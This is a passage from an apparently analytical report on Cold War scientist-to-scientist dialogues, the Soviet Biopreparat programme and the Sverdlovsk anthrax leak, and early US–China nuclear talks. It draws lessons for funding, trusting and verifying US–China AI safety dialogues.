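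Dialogues are especially vulnerable to a donor who wants results by a fixed date. Eight years passed between the breakfast in India and the ABM Treaty. A reviewer who visited Doty's group halfway through that period would have found Soviet scientists still arguing for missile defence, and might reasonably have recommended closing the group.

### Donors to the AI talks

IDAIS, the series that most deliberately follows Pugwash, belongs to the Safe AI Forum, an American charity. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that the Forum began in 2023 inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. FAR.AI received the Forum's donations and handled its administration until the Forum became independent in 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, then joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

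The Forum's largest published grants come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended both under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Packard, set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, gives to many causes and is not known for a position on AI risk. The grants Coefficient recommended make up about 72% of the published total. Their true share of the funding may be lower, because donors need not announce their gifts and hosts often pay for rooms and meals.

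Other wealthy individuals support talks. The investor Nicolas Berggruen's institute hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice in 2024 and helps to pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. That dialogue's other funder, the Minderoo Foundation, gets its money from Andrew Forrest, an Australian whose mining company sells most of its iron ore to China. Nobody has shown that this affects the discussions, but an American politician could attack Forrest's role as others attacked Eaton's.

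Chinese funding comes largely from the state, as Soviet funding did. Tsinghua is a public university. The national and city governments fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host IDAIS in 2024 and which Guest and colleagues described in 2023 as a leading developer of AI models. American donors cannot easily fund a meeting in China on their own. Since 2017, foreign charities without a registered office there have needed a Chinese partner, which must notify the police even of temporary activities. Chinese hosts therefore provide official acceptance as well as money, and they can withdraw both.

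These sums are small but generous by the standards of Pugwash. Packard's grant for 2025 was worth more than the American branch's income in 1964, even after adjusting for inflation. In 2019 Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that he could hardly imagine an influential series of conferences between top scientists struggling to raise $500,000 a year today. Philanthropy as a whole is far richer than it was in the 1960s, but MacArthur's exit suggests that a particular subject may still have only one or two large donors.

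### Whether donors choose the subject

Coefficient Giving thinks advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and critics say that donors with this belief decide what the talks are about. This complaint is part of a wider argument about large foundations. The British Academy's *Philanthropy and global disorder* suggests that these foundations may have to become more accountable for how they decide to spend their money, as well as for how they made it.

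A donor can influence a dialogue's agenda without writing it, by choosing which organiser to fund. The Safe AI Forum's stated mission is global coordination to minimise extreme AI risks, so its donors know roughly what participants will discuss. A dialogue on lost jobs, or on access to AI in poorer countries, would need a different organiser and probably a different donor. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which have other funders, have concentrated on military AI. This is consistent with donors influencing the agenda, although the participants are security specialists who would probably have chosen that subject whoever paid.

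Coefficient Giving has also supported historical research that makes such talks look worthwhile. Its *History of Philanthropy* lists case studies it supported, including one on Pugwash and another on donors and nuclear weapons, both by the historian Paul Rubinson. Karnofsky based his favourable judgement of Pugwash on a literature review from this project, though he admitted that he had not seen a detailed case for its impact. Nothing suggests that Rubinson shaped his findings to suit Coefficient. But a foundation looking for examples of successful philanthropy is more likely to commission a study of Pugwash than of a forgotten conference that achieved nothing.

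Guest and colleagues advise organisers to use money from non-partisan donors, meaning those without strong ties to a political party or a markedly friendly or hostile attitude to a participating country. They cite Eaton as a cautionary example. Coefficient has no obvious leaning towards Beijing, but Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats win elections, which is awkward while Trump is president. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a Chinese official could wonder whether talks about restraint served an American company, even if the Forum's staff never thought about it. Guest and colleagues don't address donors with strong opinions on AI itself, and ruling them out would leave very few.

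The usual defence of this funding is that nobody else will pay. That was largely true of Pugwash, whose founders wrote to wealthy people in several countries and received mostly small gifts and refusals. It is less true now, as Packard's grants show. Concern about extreme risks also exists independently of the donors. Scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have reputations and posts that do not depend on the Forum, and Xi has spoken publicly about loss of control. Coefficient's money helps explain why a regular meeting on extreme risks exists, but it is a poor explanation of why eminent scientists from both countries agree to attend.

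More donors would make the talks harder to dismiss and easier to keep going. If Coefficient left, Packard would have to more than triple its total giving to replace Coefficient's published grants. Governments outside the rivalry could also contribute. Austria paid for Pugwash in 1958, and Singapore's government has supported the conferences behind the Singapore Consensus. Such hosts may want something in return, if only publicity. The 1958 conference ended with a public ceremony in Vienna, where the Austrian president and Cyrus Eaton spoke.

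## Charges of propaganda and espionage

Pugwash would have had enemies in Washington even without Eaton's money. They accused it of spreading Soviet propaganda, helping Soviet intelligence, and misleading the Western public about what Moscow wanted. Critics often combined these charges, but each needs its own evidence. The Soviet Communist Party's instructions to its delegates can prove propaganda. Proving espionage requires evidence that someone gave away a secret, and proving that the talks misled the public requires signs that people believed what they heard. The surviving records strongly support the charge of propaganda but support the other two much less.

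### The Senate report of 1961

In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee released a 139-page staff analysis of the Pugwash conferences. FAS printed its 15 conclusions in a newsletter that September. The staff wrote that people with records of supporting communist causes had helped start Pugwash, and that the Soviet Academy, which was under party discipline, chose the Soviet delegates. These delegates had far more political and military experience than the Americans, who came only as individuals. According to the staff, the Soviet delegates pushed for unanimous statements and tried to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression. The staff also complained of secrecy, because Khrushchev had received the full proceedings but the American public had not.

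Much of this was true. Joliot-Curie was a communist, and the party did control the Academy. But the staff had little evidence of how the conferences had affected the Americans. The historian Paul Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, found that the staff relied on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Such coverage proved only that communists liked the conferences. The staff even conceded that their charge of enforced unanimity might not apply to the latest conference, held in Moscow in late 1960. None of the 15 conclusions accused anyone of spying.

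Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the investigation, put the case more crudely on television in Cleveland that June, saying that the Soviet scientists were all political tools and that Americans who met them were "deceived and misled". The quotation comes from a letter by Eaton, who was not a neutral witness, in BRACERS, the catalogue of Bertrand Russell's papers.

The report did little harm at first, since Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, had attended Pugwash himself. During the 1963 test ban hearings, conservative senators revived the attack, saying that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their country was planning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing in September 1961. But Sakharov, who worked on the bombs, recalled learning of the decision from Khrushchev only that July, so the scientists may have told Wiesner what they believed. Wiesner had good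 reason to think they were sincere, but they could not speak for Khrushchev.

President Johnson was more afraid of Dodd than Kennedy had been. In September 1964 Doty and Wiesner asked Johnson to send a greeting to a Pugwash conference, as Kennedy had done. A State Department official warned that a greeting might bring criticism from Congress in an election year, and the White House refused. That autumn, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) again took up Soviet influence on the conferences.

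### How Moscow prepared its delegates

Soviet records confirm more of the propaganda charge than Dodd's staff could have known. Fabian Lüscher, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse, used the Academy's archives to reconstruct how the party managed its delegates. The party's highest body approved the four Soviet citizens who went to the first conference in 1957. Their leader was Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Academy who had been a party member since 1932. Another of the four, Pavlichenko, monitored the meeting for the KGB.

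For the second conference, in Quebec in 1958, the Soviet delegates received 12 pages of instructions. They were to win scientists over to a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, remind everyone of the Sputnik satellite, and blame radiation hazards on bombs but never on peaceful reactors. At the third, in Austria that September, they were to make propaganda for the achievements of Soviet science and get the participants to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East.

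After a meeting, the Soviet delegates had to show that they had followed their instructions. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but in their private report the Soviet delegates told their superiors that they had argued with the Americans from the start, and named Doty as one of those who had provoked disputes. Each account was written to suit its audience, and either one alone would give a misleading idea of the meeting.

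The Soviet delegates certainly tried to spread propaganda, but it is harder to tell when they succeeded. In 1964, after a conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, the organisers announced that a working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, complained that this served Soviet propaganda. It did, but many people in Washington and allied capitals also disliked the plan, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it that December. The Western scientists in the group could have come to oppose it without Soviet persuasion.

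Bernard Feld, who ran the American branch of Pugwash, told Thompson that talking to some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe was worth conceding a small propaganda advantage. That was reasonable for anyone who valued the private discussions, but it lost the Americans goodwill among the officials they hoped to influence. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller suggested confining political speeches to a session of the whole conference to keep them out of the working groups. It is not clear that anyone tried it.

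### Western briefings and communist critics

Western governments also used the meetings. Wiesner reported to Eisenhower's science advisers as soon as he got back from Quebec in 1958. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans intended to plant official views at the next conference. In 1965 it learned that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants but sent no officials, so that the department could more easily disown a meeting that went badly.

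American and Soviet scientists faced very different consequences for ignoring official advice. After the Karlovy Vary and Venice conferences, the State Department warned Feld that it might stop supporting Pugwash unless the public statements became more balanced. The Americans mostly carried on as before, but a Soviet scientist who defied the Central Committee could hardly have expected to travel to the next conference.

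Many participants worried more about the CIA than about the Kremlin. In February 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had secretly financed many student, academic and other organisations. Feld wrote with relief that the foundations the CIA had used as fronts had all turned Pugwash down. His colleague Eugene Rabinowitch was less sure. He recalled that one of them, the Kaplan Fund, might have given Pugwash $3,500, perhaps before the CIA began to use it. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that Pugwash had received $100,000 from the agency in 1961, but he had no evidence.

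Some communists thought Pugwash was working for the West. An H-Diplo/ISSF review notes that Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. China regarded agreement between American and Soviet scientists as suspicious in itself. It had sent the physicist Zhou Peiyuan to the first conference but stayed away for about 25 years after 1960, as it quarrelled with Moscow. In 1963 it denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the existing powers' nuclear monopoly.

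### What the spies could learn

Soviet intelligence took a close interest in the talks. Besides Pavlichenko at Pugwash, a KGB colonel sat in on the 1967 meeting of Doty's group. Notes that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin brought to Britain in 1992 list a code name for Arbatov, a Dartmouth regular, and describe the agency using him to cultivate prominent Americans, including the future secretary of state Cyrus Vance. This was an effort to gain influence, which is different from stealing secrets. No published document identifies a nuclear secret that an American gave away at Pugwash or Dartmouth, although most KGB files remain closed.

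Both sides did learn how the other's experts thought, which is useful to an intelligence service even when nobody breaks the law. Pugwash may have helped the KGB in this way, and similar contacts helped the CIA. The CIA's 1984 assessment of Soviet research on nuclear winter relied mostly on information from international scientists and diplomats, though the agency also questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected.

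### Whether the public believed it

Soviet leaders certainly wanted Pugwash to improve their image. In August 1957, at Gromyko's suggestion, the Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of the first conference. Within two weeks 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's proposal to suspend nuclear tests without inspections. The peace campaign continued while the Soviet Union was testing bombs. In September 1958 an audience of 10,000 in Vienna heard Pugwash's declaration on the dangers of nuclear war. Ten days later Khrushchev ended the Soviet testing pause he had announced in March, though the United States and Britain had kept testing throughout.

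There is little sign that this changed Western opinion of Soviet aims. Pugwash avoided publicity in the West, and most people heard little about it. Even among the British scientists Rotblat surveyed, only 48% supported Pugwash, while 27% opposed it and the rest were indifferent. Of the 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences who replied to an American survey, 13 opposed the meetings, citing distrust of Soviet intentions and doubts about whether scientists should discuss disarmament. Most senators at the test ban hearings assumed the Soviets would cheat. The Soviet public was most exposed to the campaign, through newspapers that presented eminent foreigners as supporters of the party's policy.

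### The KGB and nuclear winter

The boldest claim of Soviet deception concerns nuclear winter. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said the KGB was especially proud of having "created the myth of nuclear winter". The science writer Matt Ridley presents this as one possible origin of the theory, but acknowledges that Tretyakov relied on what colleagues had told him and on research at the Russian spy school.

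Tretyakov told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB wanted to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe, so it passed a false climate report from the Soviet Academy to peace groups and to contacts of the Swedish journal *Ambio*. *Ambio* did publish the 1982 paper that started the research, but it was written by Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, and Birks, an American. Crutzen had already been studying smoke from forest fires, so he did not need the KGB to give him the idea. Five American scientists wrote the main paper of 1983. No copy of the false report has been found.

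In the borrowing that can be traced, Soviet modellers drew on Western papers. But the nuclear winter theory became useful to Soviet propagandists. In 1984 Soviet scientists ran the American scenario of a 100-megaton attack on cities, and spokesmen cited the result to argue against the limited nuclear war they said Washington was planning. Historians have found that the theory also influenced serious debate in both countries.

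Even if the KGB promoted the nuclear winter theory, that would not make it false, because the theory depends on physical questions such as how much soot a burning city produces. In 1984 the CIA examined how Moscow exploited nuclear winter but took no position on the science. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* (2025) does not separate the two questions. It calls the theory part of a KGB disinformation operation and warns, perhaps correctly, that Russia planned to revive the fear of nuclear winter among Americans.

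### Reports to the Kremlin

The strongest reply to the critics is that a delegate who has to repeat the party line abroad can still report accurately on what he heard there. Topchiev did this with a proposal from Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born American physicist, who suggested in 1958 that 10 or 15 American and Soviet scientists hold private talks. That June, Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme put the idea to Khrushchev, and the leadership approved it the same month. The talks took place in Moscow in 1960 and led to Doty's study group.

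In September 1959 Szilard also sent Khrushchev a paper arguing that the two countries could live with a balance of nuclear terror. The argument contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev told the Central Committee that the paper was in effect a "cynical price list" of cities to destroy, and advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union. But he passed it on, so the leaders could read an argument that he could not have defended in public.

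This reply fails if the delegates do not know the truth or are afraid to tell it, as happened with Soviet biological weapons. Foreigners may then take home a false assurance from people they have come to trust. The reply is also weaker if delegates slant their reports to please their superiors, as the Soviet account of the 1960 conference suggests they sometimes did. An honest report to the Kremlin also does not correct a misleading statement to the press. Western scientists could therefore reasonably use a controlled delegation to send an argument to Moscow, but they needed independent evidence, such as seismic records, for any important fact the delegation gave them.

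### Suspicion of the AI dialogues

Chinese participants in AI dialogues raise the same problem. Guest and colleagues expect them to have closer government ties, on average, than the Americans, and compare them with the Soviet delegates to Pugwash. They would still invite Chinese participants, but warn that these ties may limit what the participants can say and affect how others interpret it. The reported travel rules for Chinese researchers resemble the Soviet ones, but no instructions as detailed as those of 1958 have become public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely officials direct what Chinese participants say.

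American critics worry more about leaks of technology. Guest and colleagues take the risk seriously, because a careless remark about how to build stronger models could speed up the race and give more developers dangerous abilities. Fear of leaks could also make companies unwilling to let their staff attend. Guest and colleagues recommend banning the sharing of technical details, choosing participants who are likely to follow the rules, and discussing concepts more than methods.

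No prosecutor has publicly traced a leak to an AI dialogue. The best-documented allegations, against the former Google engineer and the Chinese companies accused of distillation, do not involve such dialogues. The Chinese think tank that wanted access to Mythos asked Anthropic openly.

Others fear that talks will lead to an agreement that only the United States keeps. *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes discussion and crisis channels but opposes binding limits. It cites the naval treaty of 1922, which restricted battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, after the other countries had planned their fleets around the limits. But the United States had for years failed to build all the ships that the naval treaties allowed, which weakens the example. The Soviet Union's secret breach of the ban on biological weapons, which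 had no inspections, is a better precedent for R Street's argument. That breach is a reason to avoid limits nobody can check, but it does not show that the talks themselves do harm.

Some former officials think the United States would lose more by staying away from talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the new official AI talks at an event in July 2026. According to Chow, she said they give Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese security official could cite it as a reason to keep China's scientists at home.

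## Biopreparat and the limits of scientific contact

Through contact with Soviet scientists, Americans learned almost nothing about the largest biological weapons programme ever known. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and secretly violated it from the day it took effect in 1975. In the 1980s American biologists met Soviet colleagues to discuss the treaty, toured a Soviet military institute and accepted a false explanation of an accident that might have revealed the programme. The programme remained hidden until defectors exposed it.

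### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention with a draft that banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

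Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970 and soon advised the Politburo, helped persuade the Soviet leadership to pursue weapons based on genetic engineering. Soviet biology was then far behind the West's, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that Ovchinnikov promoted genetic engineering as a source of weapons because that was the quickest way to get money for it. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said it, and the government's papers on the decision remain secret, but former weapons scientists almost all named him as the person who had mattered most. Velikhov later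 used similar access to the leadership to open Soviet test sites to Americans.

In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Its main secret project, code-named Ferment, used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites an estimate by Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, that the whole Soviet bioweapons programme employed about 70,000 people. By his count, 40,000 of them worked at Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries. Seven or eight of these facilities could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

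By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them, although the weapons in stock still used ordinary strains. Aircraft would have sprayed the germs or dropped them in small bombs. The aircraft could have reached Alaska but not the rest of the United States, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets were Europe and China.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory known as Compound 19. When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from spring 1979. The National Security Archive reports that they found there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and that the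 defence minister had visited the city. Washington concluded that spores had escaped from a weapons plant, but it kept most of its evidence secret.

Romanenko, a local health official, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues knew the meat story was "utter nonsense". They still spent months seizing and testing meat, while KGB agents took the medical records from his office.

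Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on the outbreak, tried for years to investigate it. In 1986 he asked again through Martin Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash, and that August he spent four days in Moscow with doctors who had dealt with the epidemic. In October the geneticist Joshua Lederberg led a group from CISAC, the National Academy of Sciences' committee, that heard much the same account. One of the doctors, Vladimir Nikiforov, showed the group autopsy slides and answered questions for hours. Lederberg (1986) wrote in a private memo that he had "very little doubt" the doctors were describing intestinal anthrax, and he advised his government to stop citing the epidemic as a treaty violation. But he did not clear the laboratory itself, and he suggested asking the Soviets to allow some form of inspection.

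The October meeting, where the Americans discussed how to strengthen the treaty, took place at Ovchinnikov's own institute, though he was abroad. ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare* reports that *The Wall Street Journal* had already named him as the director of military research in genetics. His institute was helping to break the treaty at the time. Its current director has since said that it was one of the main bodies carrying out the secret decrees, which he describes as work on "biosecurity".

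In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented the contaminated-meat explanation for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said that a plant near Sverdlovsk had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly, that animals fed the meal had caught anthrax, and that people had bought the meat privately. They reported 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account "plausible" and said the American one needed review. An editorial in the same issue of the FAS journal called the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited".

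The audience had some reason to believe the doctors, who had worked in Sverdlovsk during the epidemic. Anthrax caught from food and anthrax caught from the air produce similar symptoms once the infection spreads through the blood. Some of the speakers may also have believed the story. Nikiforov's assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, told Lederberg that until 1986 she had not known the epidemic had any political importance. The American government had also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others found that the samples were mostly bee droppings. But the Americans had seen only the evidence Soviet officials allowed them to see, and none had been to Sverdlovsk to check it.

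### Mapping the victims

Meselson kept asking to go, and his team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of the dead that the government had compiled to compensate families. They also read gravestones and pathologists' notes, and interviewed relatives and survivors about where each victim had been in early April 1979.

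*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced 60 of 66 patients to a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages up to 50 kilometres away. Several victims had been in the strip only for army reserve classes, which began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. The spores had therefore travelled through the air from the compound on 2 April.

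The team then estimated how many spores had escaped. In a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2% of the workers died. One large experiment on monkeys suggests this relation between dose and risk:

*P* = Φ(0.7 × log₁₀(*D*/8,000))

*P* is the share of people who die, *D* is the number of spores each inhales, and 8,000 is the Pentagon's lower estimate of the dose that kills half of them. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a share between 0 and 1. A dose of nine spores gives a death rate of about 2%, because a few people are much more susceptible than the rest. For the workers to inhale nine spores each at that distance, about four billion must have escaped, weighing a few milligrams. A different set of monkey experiments implies about 150 times as many spores, or nearly a gram.

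Meselson had now disproved the explanation he had found plausible in 1988. Earlier contact had helped him do it, since his team included Yampolskaya and three Americans who had taken part in the 1988 meetings. But the study could not establish what the laboratory had been making, and it came too late to expose the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, had already said in May 1992 that the military was to blame.

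### Pasechnik, Alibek and the visits of 1991

Lederberg's group kept meeting Soviet biologists, and the talks became more technical. In 1989 the Americans proposed limits on how much of each dangerous germ a country could keep for defensive research. At a meeting in Moscow on 6 October, a Soviet colonel objected that the limits were too loose because they would allow 500 tons of anthrax, although his own country had factories ready to make thousands of tons of agents.

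The next day the Americans became the first foreigners to enter the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. The chief of the Soviet General Staff had approved the visit at the last minute. According to the National Academy of Sciences (1989), the director said the institute did no secret work and made nothing in large quantities. The laboratories the Americans saw were fairly primitive and contained nothing to contradict him.

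Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in the same city, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates his escape to March, but Leitenberg, his co-author on a history of the programme, puts it in late October.) Pasechnik gave the British and American governments their first detailed account of the programme from a senior insider. Both governments pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it, raising it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev, the Soviet leader most willing to let Americans inspect nuclear sites, repeatedly denied that the biological programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

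In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. They knew from his information what to look for. At an institute in Siberia, a scientist let slip to the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world had permission to keep. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the visitors found a chamber that seemed designed for testing germs spread by explosives. Their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive, but the visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth.

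A Soviet team toured American sites that December. One of its members was Alibek, then known as Kanatjan Alibekov, whose memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek), describes a Soviet network of more than forty sites. He had believed that the Americans still had a weapons programme and was surprised to find none. He left for the United States in 1992. A similar visit in August 1972 had failed to reassure the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Petrovsky may have had political reasons to look unimpressed, but Alibek had run a weapons factory and could tell that the sites he toured were not weapons factories.

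### Why the seismologists did better

No government can keep the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test inside its borders, but a biological weapons laboratory normally releases nothing that a distant instrument can detect. Even after the leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, the researchers could interpret the evidence only by going there and talking to families.

Getting inside a laboratory does not settle the question either, because researchers need dangerous germs to test vaccines and grow them in the same equipment that a weapons maker would use. At the October 1986 meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1986), Lederberg said that defining forbidden work might be harder than verifying its absence. Making weapons took little equipment, and the treaty set no clear limit on production. By contrast, the limit on underground nuclear tests was a number that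 seismologists could check.

Many of the Soviet scientists the Americans met probably could not have told them the truth. Several members of the 1986 delegation said officials had briefed them on Sverdlovsk for the first time just before the meeting. The biological weapons programme had its own security clearance, stricter than the one for nuclear weapons. Those who knew about the programme had a duty to lie. Many of them thought they were catching up with the Americans, because KGB officers told them the United States had secretly continued its own programme. American agencies had spread that story through a double agent until 1971, although Leitenberg doubts it influenced the Soviet decision.

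### Opening the sites

Defenders of scientific contact can point to the American and European programmes that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research after 1991. These programmes gave foreigners regular access to Biopreparat's institutes and to those of the agriculture ministry. According to Leitenberg, the foreigners could confirm that the institutes were now doing legitimate work, and almost no weapons expertise seems to have spread abroad. The National Academy's group took part. Its immediate priority in January 1995, according to a memo by Husbands and Peterson (1995), *Summary of Decisions and Assignments from October 14th Meeting*, was to win final approval for two projects at Vector, the Siberian institute where Kelly had heard about smallpox.

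People who had met in the 1980s could start such projects more easily than strangers could. But the collapse of the Soviet state and its scientists' need for money explain the new access better than those earlier meetings do. The Russian defence ministry could still refuse access. In September 1992 Russia promised to open its military laboratories, as well as non-military sites, to Britain and the United States. British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by April 1994, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, but talks on the military sites ended in 1996 without opening them.

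The convention still has no inspectors. An Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (1993) identified 21 measures that might help verify compliance, and governments spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not detect cheating and could expose American companies' secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the treaty will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections, but they see little chance of rapid progress.

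### Data centres and laboratories

R Street applies this history to AI and argues that research which obeys a treaty would look the same as research which breaks it. That is true of some AI work, but other work is much easier to see:

| AI activity | What outsiders could observe | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Building a very large data centre | Construction, power supply and heat | Underground test |
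| Releasing a model | How the model behaves | Underground test |
| Training a frontier model | Months of heavy chip use, if they can see a site's records | Between the two |
| Adapting an existing model for cyberattacks | Very little, because it needs few chips | Dual-use laboratory |
| Inventing a better training method | Very little until someone uses it openly | Dual-use laboratory |
| Using AI to improve AI inside a company | Computer use that resembles ordinary work | Dual-use laboratory |

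A team that teaches a model to find flaws in software may want to repair them or exploit them, just as a biologist may grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb. A visitor and a host could disagree about the purpose of the work even if both were honest. A ban on dangerous research would therefore depend much more on people inside than an agreement on large data centres, which could rely partly on outside observation.

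Those people may take a long time to come forward. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If it had 9,000 scientists and engineers throughout, that was one senior defector per 135,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 researchers would produce one about every 270 years. A single case is a poor basis for a forecast. American AI researchers are also much freer than Soviet weapons scientists were, since they change employers often and can talk to journalists. But researchers on a secret Chinese project, or a classified American one, would face far greater risks if they spoke.

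Insiders can also be wrong. Alibek said that the Soviet Union had prepared to put germs on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that it had such a warhead. Governments need to check what a whistleblower tells them, and visits are one way to do it. The experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 learned far more than Lederberg's group had in Leningrad 15 months earlier, mainly because Pasechnik had told their governments where to look. Visitors to an AI company would need to know which records to request and which employees to interview, because they could learn little from looking at rows of similar computers.

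## US–China nuclear dialogues as a trial of the Cold War method

The scientific talks described so far were with the Soviet Union, so their results may have depended more on that country than on the method. American scientists later used the same method to discuss nuclear weapons with China. Panofsky and Garwin, who had met Soviet scientists through CISAC, also took part in the talks with China. These talks are the best available test of whether the method works elsewhere, though an imperfect one, because they began as the Cold War was ending and China had far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union.

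### Zhou Peiyuan and early Pugwash

China sent the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, who had earned his doctorate at Caltech in 1928, to the first Pugwash conference in 1957. He could have become a link between the two countries' scientists, but senior Communist Party officials helped choose China's delegates, shape what they said and set their objectives, according to *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners and show solidarity with Moscow. In 1960 they may also have hoped to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Barrett (2022) points out in *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* that scientists abroad still had some freedom in how they handled conversations and reported them at home. Zhou met Wiesner at the Moscow conference in 1960. China then stopped attending, and the two men renewed contact only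 when Wiesner visited China in 1974.

China was therefore absent from the discussions of the test ban. In 1963 Zhu Guangya, the chief technical organiser of China's bomb project, drafted a report on the treaty for Premier Zhou Enlai, titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam" (Wang 2019, *Controlled Exchanges*). Zhu argued that the superpowers had already done most of the tests they needed and could continue underground, while China had not yet tested at all. He had a point, because Kennedy hoped the treaty would keep China from getting the bomb.

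Zhou Peiyuan survived the Cultural Revolution, apparently because the premier had put him on a private list of people to protect, according to FAS. He returned to Pugwash in 1985, at a meeting in Brazil.

### Panofsky in Beijing

By then Panofsky was advising China on a particle collider in Beijing, which had earned him the trust of Chinese physicists. During a visit there on 23 May 1988, he proposed regular talks on arms control to about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Only an American student accompanied him, to take notes.

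Zhu, whose approval Panofsky needed, stayed away. The Columbia physicist and Nobel laureate T. D. Lee arranged for Zhu and Panofsky to have lunch the next day. China's Nationalist government had sent Lee and Zhu to the United States in 1946, in the same small group of students, to learn how to make atomic bombs. Zhu told Panofsky he would do his best.

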